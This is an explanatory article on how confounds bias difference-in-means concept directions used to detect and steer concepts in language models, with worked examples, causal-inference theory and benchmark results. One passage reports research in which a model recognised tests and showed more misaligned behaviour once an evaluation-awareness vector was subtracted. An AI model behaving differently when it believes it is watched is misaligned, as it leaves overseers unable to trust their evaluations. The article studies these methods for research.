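# Confounding in difference-in-means concept directions

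## What is a difference-in-means direction, and what is it used for?

A difference-in-means direction is a vector that researchers use to locate a concept, such as honesty or refusal, inside a language model. They run the model on texts that have the concept and on texts that lack it, average the model's internal numbers over each group, and subtract the second average from the first. They can then use the vector to detect the concept in new texts, or to push the model towards it while it writes. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) calls the technique widely used.

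Subtraction removes only what the two groups of texts share on average. If the honest texts are also shorter than the dishonest ones, come from another source, or follow a different instruction, the vector includes those differences along with the difference in honesty. Statisticians call such an extra difference a confound.

### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Many of the experiments below use Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in each activation. Each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which the next layer takes as input.

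Computing a direction requires choosing a layer and a token position. The position matters because information in these models flows only forward along the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, illustrate this with the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model cannot yet tell the two meanings apart at the word "bar" because the words that distinguish them come later. Researchers therefore often take the activation at the last token, as *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) does with the last token of the prompt. Others average over a passage. Venhoff and colleagues studied "backtracking", in which a reasoning model drops one approach and tries another. They averaged over the tokens of each backtracking passage and the token just before it. To choose a layer, they estimated how strongly a candidate vector from each layer would shift the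 model's next-token prediction, and the estimates peaked in the middle layers.

An activation with 2,304 entries is a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, so texts with more of the concept have activations that lie further along it. The hypothesis covers simple attributes such as sentiment and more complex ones such as truthfulness. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that approximately linear structure is enough for practical use, without assuming that the hypothesis holds for every concept, layer or model. A difference-in-means direction can be computed even if the model does not represent the concept as a direction, because two averages always have a difference.

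### The computation

Write $h(x)$ for the activation of text $x$ at the chosen layer and position. Let $D_+$ be the $n_+$ texts labelled as having the concept and $D_-$ the $n_-$ texts labelled as lacking it. The difference-in-means direction is

$$d = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{x \in D_-} h(x).$$

Some researchers also divide $d$ by its length, because they care only about where it points.

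Take sentiment as the concept, and pretend that an activation has three entries instead of thousands. The numbers here are invented.

| Text | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| The soup was wonderful. | positive | (4, 1, 2) |
| I loved the train ride. | positive | (6, 3, 2) |
| The soup was awful. | negative | (1, 1, 2) |
| I hated the train ride. | negative | (1, 3, 4) |

The positive texts have a mean of (5, 2, 2) and the negative texts have a mean of (1, 2, 3), so $d$ = (4, 0, −1). The first entry responds to sentiment. The second responds to the subject, with a value of 1 for soup and 3 for trains, and cancels in $d$ because each subject occurs once in each group. The −1 in the third entry is due to chance, as there are only four texts.

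The vector's meaning also depends on what goes into the negative group. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes a bipolar comparison, here praise against complaint, from a unipolar one, praise against text without sentiment. These can give different directions. When no suitable negatives exist, Venhoff and colleagues subtract the mean of the whole dataset instead. If a share $p$ of the texts has the concept, with mean $\mu_+$, and the rest have mean $\mu_-$, the overall mean is $p\mu_+ + (1-p)\mu_-$. Subtracting it from $\mu_+$ leaves $(1-p)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$. As long as every text counts equally, this method shortens the vector without changing its direction.

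### Reading and steering

To measure a concept in a new text, a researcher takes the dot product of the text's activation with the direction, multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose "The film was delightful" has the activation (4, 5, 1). Its score is 4×4 + 5×0 − 1×1 = 15. If "The film was dreadful" has the activation (2, 5, 4), its score is 4. The point halfway between the two group means scores 9.5, which is a natural threshold, and both sentences fall on the correct side of it. A simple predictor like this, which predicts a label from activations, is called a probe. Most probes are also linear, but researchers usually fit their weights by training, for instance with logistic regression, rather than by subtracting means.

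The usual measure of how well such scores separate two groups is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Say three positive texts score 15, 11 and 6, and two negative texts score 8 and 4. The positive text scores higher in five of the six positive-negative pairs (the exception is 6 against 8), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance level. A value of 0 means every positive example scores below every negative one, which happens if you flip the sign of a direction that separates the groups perfectly.

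Researchers can also use the vector to steer the model, by replacing the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha d$ while the model generates text. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the activation of the dreadful film moves from (2, 5, 4) to (4, 5, 3.5), and its score rises from 4 to 12.5. The later layers then compute with the altered activation, and if the vector works as intended, the model's next words become more favourable. A negative $\alpha$ should have the opposite effect. Venhoff and colleagues found that adding their backtracking vector made the models backtrack more and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

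### Where the labels come from

The most careful way to get labelled texts is to write them in pairs. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes a software agent that builds directions on demand from 25 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair are meant to be identical except for the word that expresses the concept, such as a word marking a person as female or male.

Many concepts can't be identified by a single word, so researchers often use opposed instructions. They tell a model to express an attribute in one prompt and suppress it in another, then take the difference between the resulting activations. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, list several works that build their vectors this way. The activations are then labeled by instruction, which the model may not have followed. A related procedure uses the instructions only to produce the texts. Yang, Jiang and colleagues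 (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, had a language model answer each question twice, once working in the concept even if that made the answer less coherent, and once answering naturally without mentioning it. Although the same model writes both answers to the same question, an answer with a foreign topic forced into it may still read more awkwardly than the other.

The third source is a pair of separately collected corpora. For example, *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) subtracts the mean activation of control posts from that of posts about self-harm. Such corpora contain real language, but they have not been matched to each other.

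Suppose someone builds a sentiment direction from praise on a restaurant website and complaints in a railway's customer-service inbox. Every label is correct, but the praise is short, chatty and about food, while the complaints are long, formal and full of dates and refunds. In the toy example above, the entry for the subject would no longer cancel. It would be 1 in every positive text and 3 in every negative one, so the direction would contain −2 at that place. A neutral sentence about a train would then score four points lower than a neutral sentence about soup.

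*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) states that the difference in means approximately isolates the target concept only when the other components of the activations have similar means in both groups. The underlying causal question is how the concept alone affects the activation.

### Why so simple a method is widely used

The method needs little compute because it takes only one pass of the model over each text and two averages, with no training. It also works with little data. Yang and colleagues varied the number of labelled texts per concept from 6 to 144 and found that the difference in means kept a relatively large part of its full steering effect with only a few examples, while several trained methods needed far more. The vector can also be fairly repeatable. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compares directions from two halves of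 the same data. For one model on English text, agreement was 0.858 for mean differences and 0.516 for the weights of a trained probe. For the same model on Yoruba text, agreement was only 0.105 even for mean differences. Some newer methods, such as the one in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026), start from the mean difference and refine it.

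The standard reference for how well the difference-in-means direction performs is *AxBench* (January 2025), a benchmark that tests methods on several hundred concepts, each with a short description such as "terms related to apple trees". The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. At detecting concepts, the difference-in-means direction reached an AUROC of 0.942, about the same as a trained linear probe (0.940) and far above the sparse autoencoder's own features (0.695).

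This is a high score for a subtraction, but a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and does not use activations, reached 0.914, so most of the task can evidently be done from vocabulary. The positive and negative training texts also come from different models. For each concept, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 positive texts that include the concept. The 72 negative texts are ordinary outputs of the Gemma model under study, and as Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, they answer a different set of instructions. A direction for apple trees computed from these texts therefore also points from Gemma's prose towards GPT-4o-mini's. Where the test texts come from the same two models, a direction can score well by tracking authorship rather than the concept.

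Steering went much worse. A judge model rates each response from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. Telling the model to mention the concept scored 0.894 on average, compared with 0.239 for the difference-in-means direction and 0.165 for the sparse autoencoder.

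Later work has improved the steering results of other methods more than those of the difference in means. Wu and colleagues trained single steering vectors with a new objective and scored between 0.606 and 0.892, depending on model and layer, where the difference in means had scored between 0.158 and 0.322. Both kinds of vector are added at one layer in nearly the same way, so the weakness of the difference in means seems to come less from steering with a single vector than from finding that vector by averaging. Jørgensen and Hansen chose better features for sparse autoencoders, which then steered about as well as LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the model's weights, but still not as well as prompting. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports gains of 0.36 to 0.47 points over the difference in means on the benchmark, though prompting still scored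 higher. Heyman and Vandeputte's method matched or beat prompting. They had noticed that a prompt affects some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, and trained their method to vary its strength in the same way.

The broadest check so far comes from Yang and colleagues, who compared 23 methods and also measured side effects on knowledge, reasoning and safety. No method that edits activations had a stronger effect than prompting without also doing more damage. On Gemma-2-2B, the difference-in-means direction raised the rating for presence of the concept by 0.31 points and lowered fluency by 0.26, while prompting raised the concept rating by 0.96 and lowered fluency by 0.01. The two answers in each of their training pairs shared a question and an author, so the mismatched texts in the original benchmark cannot fully explain the weak steering.

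The difference in means is less reliable for detecting some harder concepts. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares probes across many combinations of model and concept. Logistic regression separated the held-out texts perfectly in 67% of these combinations, and the difference in means did so in 17%. These figures exaggerate the gap, since both methods did very well on most combinations. But the difference in means failed mostly on deception, threat severity, causation and authorization. On the last three, logistic regression matched or exceeded its overall average, so the activations contained the information and the difference in means missed it.

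## What causal effect is the difference meant to estimate?

Someone who calls a vector "the honesty direction" usually means that honesty moves a model's activations in that direction. But the vector may mix honesty with other concepts, which *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) calls entanglement. To say how wrong the vector is, a researcher needs to define the target, which statisticians call the estimand, without referring to the difference in means.

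### The estimand

Take the sentence "The soup was wonderful." The effect of its praise is the difference between two activations: the one the model computes for the sentence as it stands, and the one it would compute if the sentence lacked the praise and were otherwise the same. Causal inference calls these *potential outcomes*, because any actual text supplies only one of them. Let $T$ be 1 if a text has the concept and 0 if it lacks it, let $b$ stand for everything else about the text, and let $h(t, b)$ be the resulting activation. The estimand is the average effect over a population of texts in which $b$ follows some distribution $P^*$:

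$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim P^*}\big[h(1,b) - h(0,b)\big].$$

The concept is the treatment here, and the activation is the outcome. Since the outcome is a vector, $\tau$ is one too. For Gemma-2-2B it consists of 2,304 average effects. With enough texts, the difference in means approaches something else:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}\big[h(1,b) \mid T=1\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h(0,b) \mid T=0\big].$$

Both terms of $\tau$ use the same $b$, but $\delta$ subtracts the average over texts without the concept from the average over texts with it, and these two groups of texts may also differ in what else they contain.

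Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, drew this distinction for models that process Spanish. They call $\delta$ the average correlational effect. To estimate $\tau$ for grammatical gender, they wrote a program that changes the gender of a noun and of every word that must agree with it, so that *el programador talentoso* becomes *la programadora talentosa*. They then averaged the differences within the pairs. In the model BERT, this vector and the plain difference in means had a cosine similarity of 0.80 for gender and 0.96 for singular versus plural, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Apparently the sentences with masculine and feminine nouns differed more in their other content than the singular and plural ones did. The paired vector is an imperfect standard, since the program got only 73 of 100 sampled sentences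 right. But probes gave similar evidence, predicting gender with over 90% accuracy on the original sentences and about 60% once the rewritten ones were added.

Much of the theory of texts as treatments comes from political science, where the outcome is a person's response. *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (Fong and Grimmer, 2023) shows that assigning texts to readers at random does not remove all confounding. Randomisation makes the readers of negative campaign advertisements similar to the readers of other advertisements, but the advertisements may still differ in what else they contain. With a language model, the same model can read every text, so there are no differences between readers to confound the comparison, but the differences among the texts still can.

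The choice of $P^*$ matters whenever the concept has different effects in different texts. In an invented example from Fong and Grimmer, a negative message lowers turnout by 5 percentage points in one kind of advertisement and by 11 in another. The average effect is 8 points if the two kinds are equally common, and 8.6 if 60% of advertisements are of the kind with the larger effect. If the two kinds are equally common overall, but three quarters of the negative advertisements are of one kind and two thirds of the non-negative ones are of the other, the plain difference in means is 10.7 points, although the true average effect is still 8.

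Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, call an effect like $\tau$ an *isolated causal effect*, because the rest of the text follows the same distribution with and without the concept. They contrast it with the *natural causal effect*, for which the rest of the text keeps the distribution it naturally has in each group. If the funny parts of film scripts are also more optimistic, the natural effect of humour includes some effect of optimism. The difference in means is therefore suitable for comparing typical funny passages with typical unfunny ones, but not for estimating the effect of humour alone.

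$P^*$ can be any distribution, but Lin and colleagues single out two practical choices, the distribution of the rest of the text in the whole corpus and its distribution in the texts that have the concept. In the earlier example of a sentiment direction built from restaurant praise and railway complaints, the second choice means asking how the activations of the restaurant reviews would change if the same reviews were complaints.

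### What a corpus must satisfy

Adding honesty to a sentence means changing its words, which changes other properties too, whereas two tablets in a drug trial can differ in a single ingredient. Fong and Grimmer call a treatment like honesty *latent*. In one experiment they discuss, the treatment was a message about voting that appealed to ethnic identity, and the control was a message that encouraged recycling. Only the treatment message urged people to vote and mentioned the month of the election, so the appeal to identity was one of several differences. Of the 29 survey experiments they reviewed, 66% were open to this kind of problem.

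Each text is therefore missing one of its two potential outcomes, and the researcher has to fill it in from other texts. This works under three assumptions.

*No unmeasured confounding* means that among texts with the same measured properties, the presence of the concept is unrelated to anything else that affects the activation. If a researcher compares praise and complaints of equal length, on the same subject and in the same register, the two groups must not differ systematically in any other property that affects the activation. Fong and Grimmer allow a property to go unmeasured if it is independent of the concept or has no effect on the outcome. Many details of an advertisement plausibly have no effect on turnout. This is much less plausible for activations, because the model has to represent the text in enough detail to continue it, and almost any property will shift some of the 2,304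 entries. Researchers on directions must therefore rely almost entirely on independence. As Fong and Grimmer point out, they do have an advantage over most social scientists, because every possible confounder is in the text and anyone who thinks of one can measure it.

*Overlap* means that every kind of text in the population occurs both with and without the concept. Amini and colleagues left out nouns for inanimate things for this reason. The Spanish word for bridge, *puente*, is always masculine, so it has no feminine version to compare it with. Likewise, the restaurant and railway corpus has no subject on which a researcher could compare praise with complaints. More texts from the same two sources would not help, but a researcher could instead collect other texts or choose a smaller population. Overlap is a weaker requirement if the population consists of the texts that have the concept.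 Each of them still needs a counterpart without the concept, but kinds of text that never have the concept can be left out.

These two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. A more detailed description of the rest of the text leaves less room for unmeasured confounding, but makes it harder to find texts that share the description and differ in the concept. Fong and Grimmer note that nobody can hold the entire text fixed while varying the concept, because a given text either has the concept or lacks it, so researchers have to adjust for a summary of the text. Lin and colleagues describe the choice of summary as a trade-off between fidelity and overlap. A language model's embedding omits little, but it has so many dimensions that some of its values will occur almost exclusively with one label.

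*Consistency* means that "with the concept" and "without the concept" each refer to something definite. A dishonest answer can change one date, leave out an awkward fact or invent a whole biography, and these presumably change the activations in different ways. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) handles this by treating each full text as a separate treatment and defining the effect of a feature, such as formality, as what happens when texts that strongly display it become more common. For dishonesty, this definition gives the average effect of a stated mix of lies. A corpus of wrong dates and a corpus of invented biographies would therefore have different estimands, even if both were labeled "dishonest" and free of confounds.

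The label can refer to several things. In *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020) distinguish the writer's intent, the reader's perception and a proxy such as a classifier's output. In work on directions, an instruction to lie sets the intent, a rating by a human or a judge model measures perception, and a keyword list serves as a proxy. Pryzant and colleagues prove that intent and perception have equal effects if readers recognise the intent correctly, there is sufficient overlap and there is no unmeasured confounding.

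Errors in a proxy label bias the estimated effect in a predictable way. Among texts with the same other properties, let $\epsilon_0$ be the share of positive labels that are wrong, and $\epsilon_1$ the share of negative labels that are wrong. After adjustment for confounds, the estimated effect is the true effect multiplied by $1 - \epsilon_0 - \epsilon_1$. Pryzant and colleagues derive this for a single number, but it holds for each entry of a vector. If the error rates are the same for all kinds of text, the vector becomes shorter and keeps its direction. If a keyword list misses more lies in long answers than in short ones, long answers count for less, and the direction turns towards the effect of lying in short ones. Pryzant and colleagues also prove that the bias can be arbitrarily large without the adjustment.

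### Confounds, consequences and parts

Holding "all else equal" requires deciding what "all else" includes. A property can accompany the concept in a corpus for any of three reasons, and each calls for a different treatment.

Length may be a confound created by how the corpus was collected. In that case, the railway complaints are long because they come from a customer-service inbox, where people write at length, and the comparison should hold length fixed.

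A property such as text length may be a consequence of the concept. Someone who lies about where they spent the evening may need several sentences of invented detail to make the story believable, which makes the text longer. Holding length fixed would then remove part of the effect of lying. Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020), in *Text and Causal Inference*, point out that such a property, a *mediator*, requires different adjustments from a confounder. A researcher who wants the total effect of lying should not adjust for length. The effect of lying apart from the extra length is a different estimand, the direct effect.

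A difference between the two groups may also be part of the concept. If a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, we can't sensibly ask how lying changes the activations while the speaker's belief in the statement stays the same. Fong and Grimmer don't separate consequences from parts when they discuss the tone of negative advertisements, which they call both a consequence of the type of advertisement and a part of the treatment. Their advice not to adjust for tone is right in either case if the aim is the total effect. The distinction matters for a direct effect, which can sensibly exclude a consequence of the concept, because excluding a part would change the concept itself.

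Researchers can also create an association by filtering their data. If a model refuses some requests because they are harmful and others because they mention violence, and researchers keep only the requests it refused, the harmless ones that remain will mention violence unusually often. Refusal is a *collider*, a property that two others influence, and Keith and colleagues warn that conditioning on a collider can introduce bias.

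Harmful requests and violent topics show how much depends on the intended concept. The two properties often occur together, but they can be separated:

| | Violent topic | Peaceful topic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | How can I poison my neighbour? | How can I forge a prescription? |
| Harmless request | How does poison kill Hamlet's father? | How do I poach an egg? |

Suppose harm adds 3 to one entry of the activation and violence adds 2 to another, and that 90% of the harmful requests in a corpus are violent but only 10% of the harmless ones are. The difference in means is then (3, 1.6), where the second entry is 2 times the 80-percentage-point gap in violence between the groups. Whether this difference is the correct estimate depends on what the researcher meant by "harmful".

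If a researcher uses "harmful" for any request that would help to do damage, whatever its subject, then violence is a confound. The correct effect is (3, 0), and the 1.6 is an error. A second researcher may want to know what changes when people set out to ask for something harmful. If such people tend to choose violent subjects, violence is a consequence of their intent, and the total effect is (3, 1.6), provided that the corpus reflects what they would write. A third researcher may want to detect requests for help with injuring people. Violence is then part of the concept, and the effect relative to peaceful, harmless requests is (3, 2).

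All three could work from the same texts, labels and activations, so analyzing those data can't show which of them is right. Keith and colleagues note that researchers usually base their causal graphs on theory, knowledge of the subject and earlier data analyses. Wibisono and Wang's method requires the user to make this decision by specifying which part of a text must stay the same. In their main example, an instructor wants a course description that attracts more students. The description's style may change, but the course's subject may not, for example from Bayesian statistics to organic chemistry.

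### Changing the activations and changing the output

So far the causal claim has been that a concept in the text changes the activations. Steering relies on a different claim, that adding the direction to the activations changes the output. In the notation of *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), this second claim is about $p(y \mid do(h := h + \alpha d))$, the probability of an output $y$ when the researcher adds the direction $d$, scaled by $\alpha$, to the activation $h$. Neither claim implies the other. The claim that a concept can be read from the activations is weaker than both, since it requires only an association.

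*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* compares questions about invented entities, such as the capital of Norlandia, with questions about real ones. A trained probe separated the two groups perfectly, and the difference-in-means direction did so almost perfectly. Adding this direction made the model refuse less often and make up more answers, though one might expect it to make the model more likely to say that it doesn't know. Confounding may explain some of this, since the paper attributes the direction partly to differences in prompt structure.

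In the paper's contrasting case, output format, a single direction both detected whether the model would wrap its answer in code marks and, when added, stopped it from doing so. But that direction came from the model's output weights, and it was nearly perpendicular to one computed from the activations for the two formats.

Poorly matched texts can't be the whole explanation, because the same split appears in features found without labels. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored sparse-autoencoder features in two Gemma models on how well they reflect the words that activate them and on how strongly they promote related words in the output. Features rarely scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary". Amplifying it a little had no effect, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared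 in the text. A feature in layer 22 made the model write fluently about hair, although its score for reflecting the input was zero. In general, early-layer features reflected the input and late-layer features drove the output.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) also reports that, across 24 families of concepts, the effect of steering correlated at 0.86 to 0.90 with a measure of how well the concept lines up with the model's output. Steering had no effect on some concepts that were present in the activations but not aligned with the output. A perfect estimate of $\tau$ could therefore steer badly. Confounding can also make a direction steer successfully. For example, a direction for harm that contains a good deal of violence may cause refusals because of the violence. Successful steering, which a later section discusses as a test, shows that a direction gives some control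 over the output but, as Joshi and colleagues argue, not that the model uses a variable corresponding to the direction's name. They compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

### When a direction need only be useful

Many engineers would reply that a direction is a tool, and that what it estimates doesn't matter as long as it works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, defends a general view of this kind. It recommends judging research by *proxy tasks*, which stand in for the real goal and give objective feedback.

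The objection is sound when a direction is used on the same kind of texts that produced it and someone can check the result. Suppose a company filters requests on its own platform, where violent requests are usually harmful. A violence component then makes the filter more accurate, and removing it just to isolate harmfulness would be a mistake. Likewise, if a steering vector is meant to make a chatbot more cheerful, people can read the answers to check whether it works. Joshi and colleagues accept that different tasks need different degrees of precision. For classification, it is enough to preserve the linear separation between the groups, and for steering, it may be enough to find a subspace that contains several related concepts.

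They reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would fail on the real task. The company's filter may fail when crime novelists join the platform, or when someone asks for harmful help in peaceful language.

Usefulness is also not enough when we use the direction as evidence about the model. If a monitor indicates that a model knows its answer is false, we may have no independent way to check, so we can trust the monitor only as far as we can trust that the direction measures that knowledge. The post's leading example uses a direction as evidence in this way. Anthropic found no misaligned behaviour when it ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was good at recognising tests. After researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. The post interprets this as evidence that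 awareness of being tested had hidden the misbehaviour. That conclusion follows only if subtracting the vector reduced the model's awareness of the test, rather than, say, its general caution.

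## How does a confound enter the direction?

A vector for evaluation awareness will include a component for general caution if the test-like texts used to compute it also made the model more cautious than the ordinary texts did. A short calculation gives the size of that component.

### The bias formula

A less extreme version of the earlier sentiment corpus of restaurant praise and railway complaints has 1,000 texts, 500 praising and 500 complaining. Of the praising texts, 450 are about restaurants and 50 about railways. Of the complaints, 50 are about restaurants and 450 about railways. Praise is the concept, and the restaurant topic is the confound. Let $T$ be 1 for praise and 0 for a complaint, and let $C$ be 1 for a restaurant and 0 for a railway.

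The simplest model of the activations is that praise and topic each add a fixed vector:

$$h = h_0 + T\,a + C\,c + \varepsilon.$$

Here $h_0$ is the part common to all texts, $a$ is the effect of praise, and $c$ is the effect of the restaurant topic. The noise $\varepsilon$ stands for everything else, and we assume it has the same average in both groups. Since praise has the same effect in every text, the estimand $\tau$ equals $a$ for any population.

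Let $\pi_1$ be the share of praising texts that are about restaurants (0.9), and $\pi_0$ the same share among complaints (0.1). The praising texts have a mean of $h_0 + a + \pi_1 c$ plus the average noise, and the complaints have a mean of $h_0 + \pi_0 c$ plus the same average noise. Subtracting gives

$$\delta = a + (\pi_1 - \pi_0)\,c = a + D\,c.$$

The imbalance $D$ is the confound's frequency among texts with the concept minus its frequency among texts without it. Econometricians call the error $Dc$ omitted-variable bias. The earlier vector (3, 1.6) for harmful requests had this error, with violence as the confound.

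Suppose $a$ = (1, 0) and $c$ = (0, 2), so that the first entry of the activation responds to praise and the second to restaurants. With $D$ = 0.8, the difference in means is (1, 1.6). Its cosine similarity is 0.53 with $a$ and 0.85 with $c$, so the "sentiment direction" points more towards restaurants than towards praise.

The bias disappears if $D$ is zero, however strongly the model represents the topic. It also disappears if $c$ is zero, however lopsided the corpus is. Between these extremes, the damage grows with the imbalance:

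| Imbalance $D$ | Difference in means | Cosine with $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | (1, 0.2) | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | (1, 0.4) | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | (1, 1) | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | (1, 1.6) | 0.53 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 0.45 |

How far the confound turns the direction depends on the length of $Dc$ relative to that of $a$. An imbalance of 10 percentage points has little effect here only because $c$ is just twice as long as $a$. If $c$ were ten times as long as $a$, the same imbalance would turn the direction by 45 degrees. This is a problem for subtle concepts, since a model may represent the language or format of a text much more strongly than, say, its honesty.

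Small imbalances also add up. With several confounds, the error is the sum of their terms, $D_1c_1 + D_2c_2 + \dots$. If twenty properties each had an imbalance of 0.1, and their effects were as long as $c$ but perpendicular to $a$ and to one another, together they would lower the cosine from 1 to about 0.75. An activation with thousands of entries has more than enough dimensions for twenty such effects.

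So far the confound's effect has been perpendicular to the concept's. If it is not, the error can change the direction's length or even its sign. Suppose the restaurant topic had the effect (−2, 0), lowering the entry that praise raises. The difference in means would be (−0.6, 0), and a researcher who used it would wrongly conclude that praise lowers that entry.

### Scores on the same corpus hide the problem

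A good detection score does not reveal the bias if the test texts have the same imbalance. Setting $h_0$ and the noise to zero, the direction (1, 1.6) gives these scores:

| Text | Number | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise of a restaurant | 450 | (1, 2) | 4.2 |
| Praise of a railway | 50 | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| Complaint about a restaurant | 50 | (0, 2) | 3.2 |
| Complaint about a railway | 450 | (0, 0) | 0 |

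A complaint about a restaurant scores far above praise of a railway, but only one in a hundred random pairings of a praising text with a complaint is of this kind, so the AUROC is 0.99. With the same model and direction, the AUROC is 0.75 on a corpus in which half of each group is about restaurants. If the association is reversed, so that most of the praise is about railways, the AUROC falls to 0.19, far below chance.

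Steering has no such protection, because adding the direction moves the second entry by 1.6 for every unit of praise, whatever the prompt is about. If the later layers use both entries, a model steered to sound more pleased may start to discuss food.

### Entangled concept vectors in image models

Researchers studying image classifiers encountered this problem before it became a concern for steering language models. Their main tool was the *concept activation vector*, which points from the activations of images without a concept to those of images with it. The TCAV method measures the share of images in a class for which a small step along this vector raises the classifier's score for that class.

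In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network learned to ignore colour, and its answers stayed the same when the researchers recoloured a bar. TCAV nevertheless gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. When colours were balanced across the two orientations, the score was zero.

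The bias formula suggests why. If the two orientations are equally common, green bars are vertical 80 percentage points more often than red ones, the same imbalance as in the sentiment corpus. If the layer does not represent colour, $a$ is zero and the difference in means between green and red images is $0.8c$, where $c$ is the effect of orientation. TCAV usually takes its vector from a trained classifier rather than from a subtraction, but the classifier learns from the same imbalanced images. A vector can therefore have substantial length, separate the two groups and affect the output even though the model does not represent the concept it is named after.

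Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, generated three sets of images of simple shapes, each with a stronger association between red and triangles than the last. When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, they showed a small positive similarity. When all triangles, and nothing else, were red, the two vectors were nearly as similar to each other as two vectors for the same concept. In the second set, TCAV also indicated that redness mattered for the class "striped triangles", although the network misclassified none of the 2,374 striped triangles in the test set and so probably did not rely on colour.

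This experiment mixes two causes, because each network had also been trained on its own version of the images. Training a network only on red triangles gives it no incentive to represent red and triangular separately. If it doesn't, $a$ and $c$ themselves point the same way, and even a perfectly balanced set of images would give similar vectors.

Nicolson and colleagues also found that the vector for "red" pointed away from those for "blue" and "green". An object that isn't red must have some other colour, so contrasting "red" with everything else also contrasts it with "blue" and "green". In a set of skin-lesion images, the vectors for regular and irregular blood vessels were mildly similar (0.11) when the negatives were images labelled as having neither, and Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negatives caused this. Some of the similarity may be legitimate, since both vectors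 compare lesions with visible vessels to lesions without them.

The same pattern appears in photographs. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, computed vectors for the 40 labelled attributes in a collection of celebrity portraits. Beards and neckties both occur mostly in pictures of men, and their vectors were similar. Editing a generated face with the "necktie" vector could also add a moustache. These vectors come from a regression of the activations on a label of 1 or −1, which gives exactly half the difference in means, so the bias formula applies to them directly. The vectors for "smiling" and "high cheekbones" were also similar, but that similarity is not an error, since smiling raises the cheeks.

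### A planted topic in a language model

These studies either found existing associations or changed them along with a network's training data. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* adds a confound to the texts used to compute a steering vector, without changing the language model. The researchers took ten concepts from the AxBench steering benchmark and sorted the instructions into five topic clusters by their activations. For each concept, they built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single cluster.

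The vector in this experiment is the target concept's mean minus the average of all the concepts' means, a close variant of the plain difference in means. It therefore includes a topic if that topic is more common in the target's texts than in the other concepts' texts. With the skewed data, the vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction was 0.849, so its cosine similarity with any direction perpendicular to the topic can be at most 0.53. The invented numbers in the sentiment example give almost exactly the same cosines, so they are not extreme.

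On the benchmark's scale from 0 to 2, the steering score fell 46%, from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed one. A vector built from a narrow dataset might steer badly for other reasons, such as a lack of variety in the examples, so the researchers also subtracted the part of the skewed vector that lay along the known topic direction. The score rose to 0.583 with the same examples. The topic component must therefore have caused nearly all of the loss.

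The repaired vector scored slightly higher than the one from the natural mix. The natural mix may have had a small topic imbalance of its own, but with ten concepts a difference of 0.018 could equally be chance. The deletion required knowing the topic of every example, which someone with an unexpected confound would not know. A later section covers the paper's own method, a projection that needs no topic labels, along with the other repairs.

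### Confounds with many values, and interactions

Length is not a yes-or-no property like the restaurant topic, and a concept may have different effects in different texts. A more general version of the formula covers both cases. Let $x$ be the value of the confound, and let $\mu_0(x)$ be the mean activation of texts that have this value and lack the concept. If there are no other confounds, the difference in means equals the average effect of the concept on the texts that have it, plus

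$$\sum_x \mu_0(x)\,\big[P(x \mid T=1) - P(x \mid T=0)\big].$$

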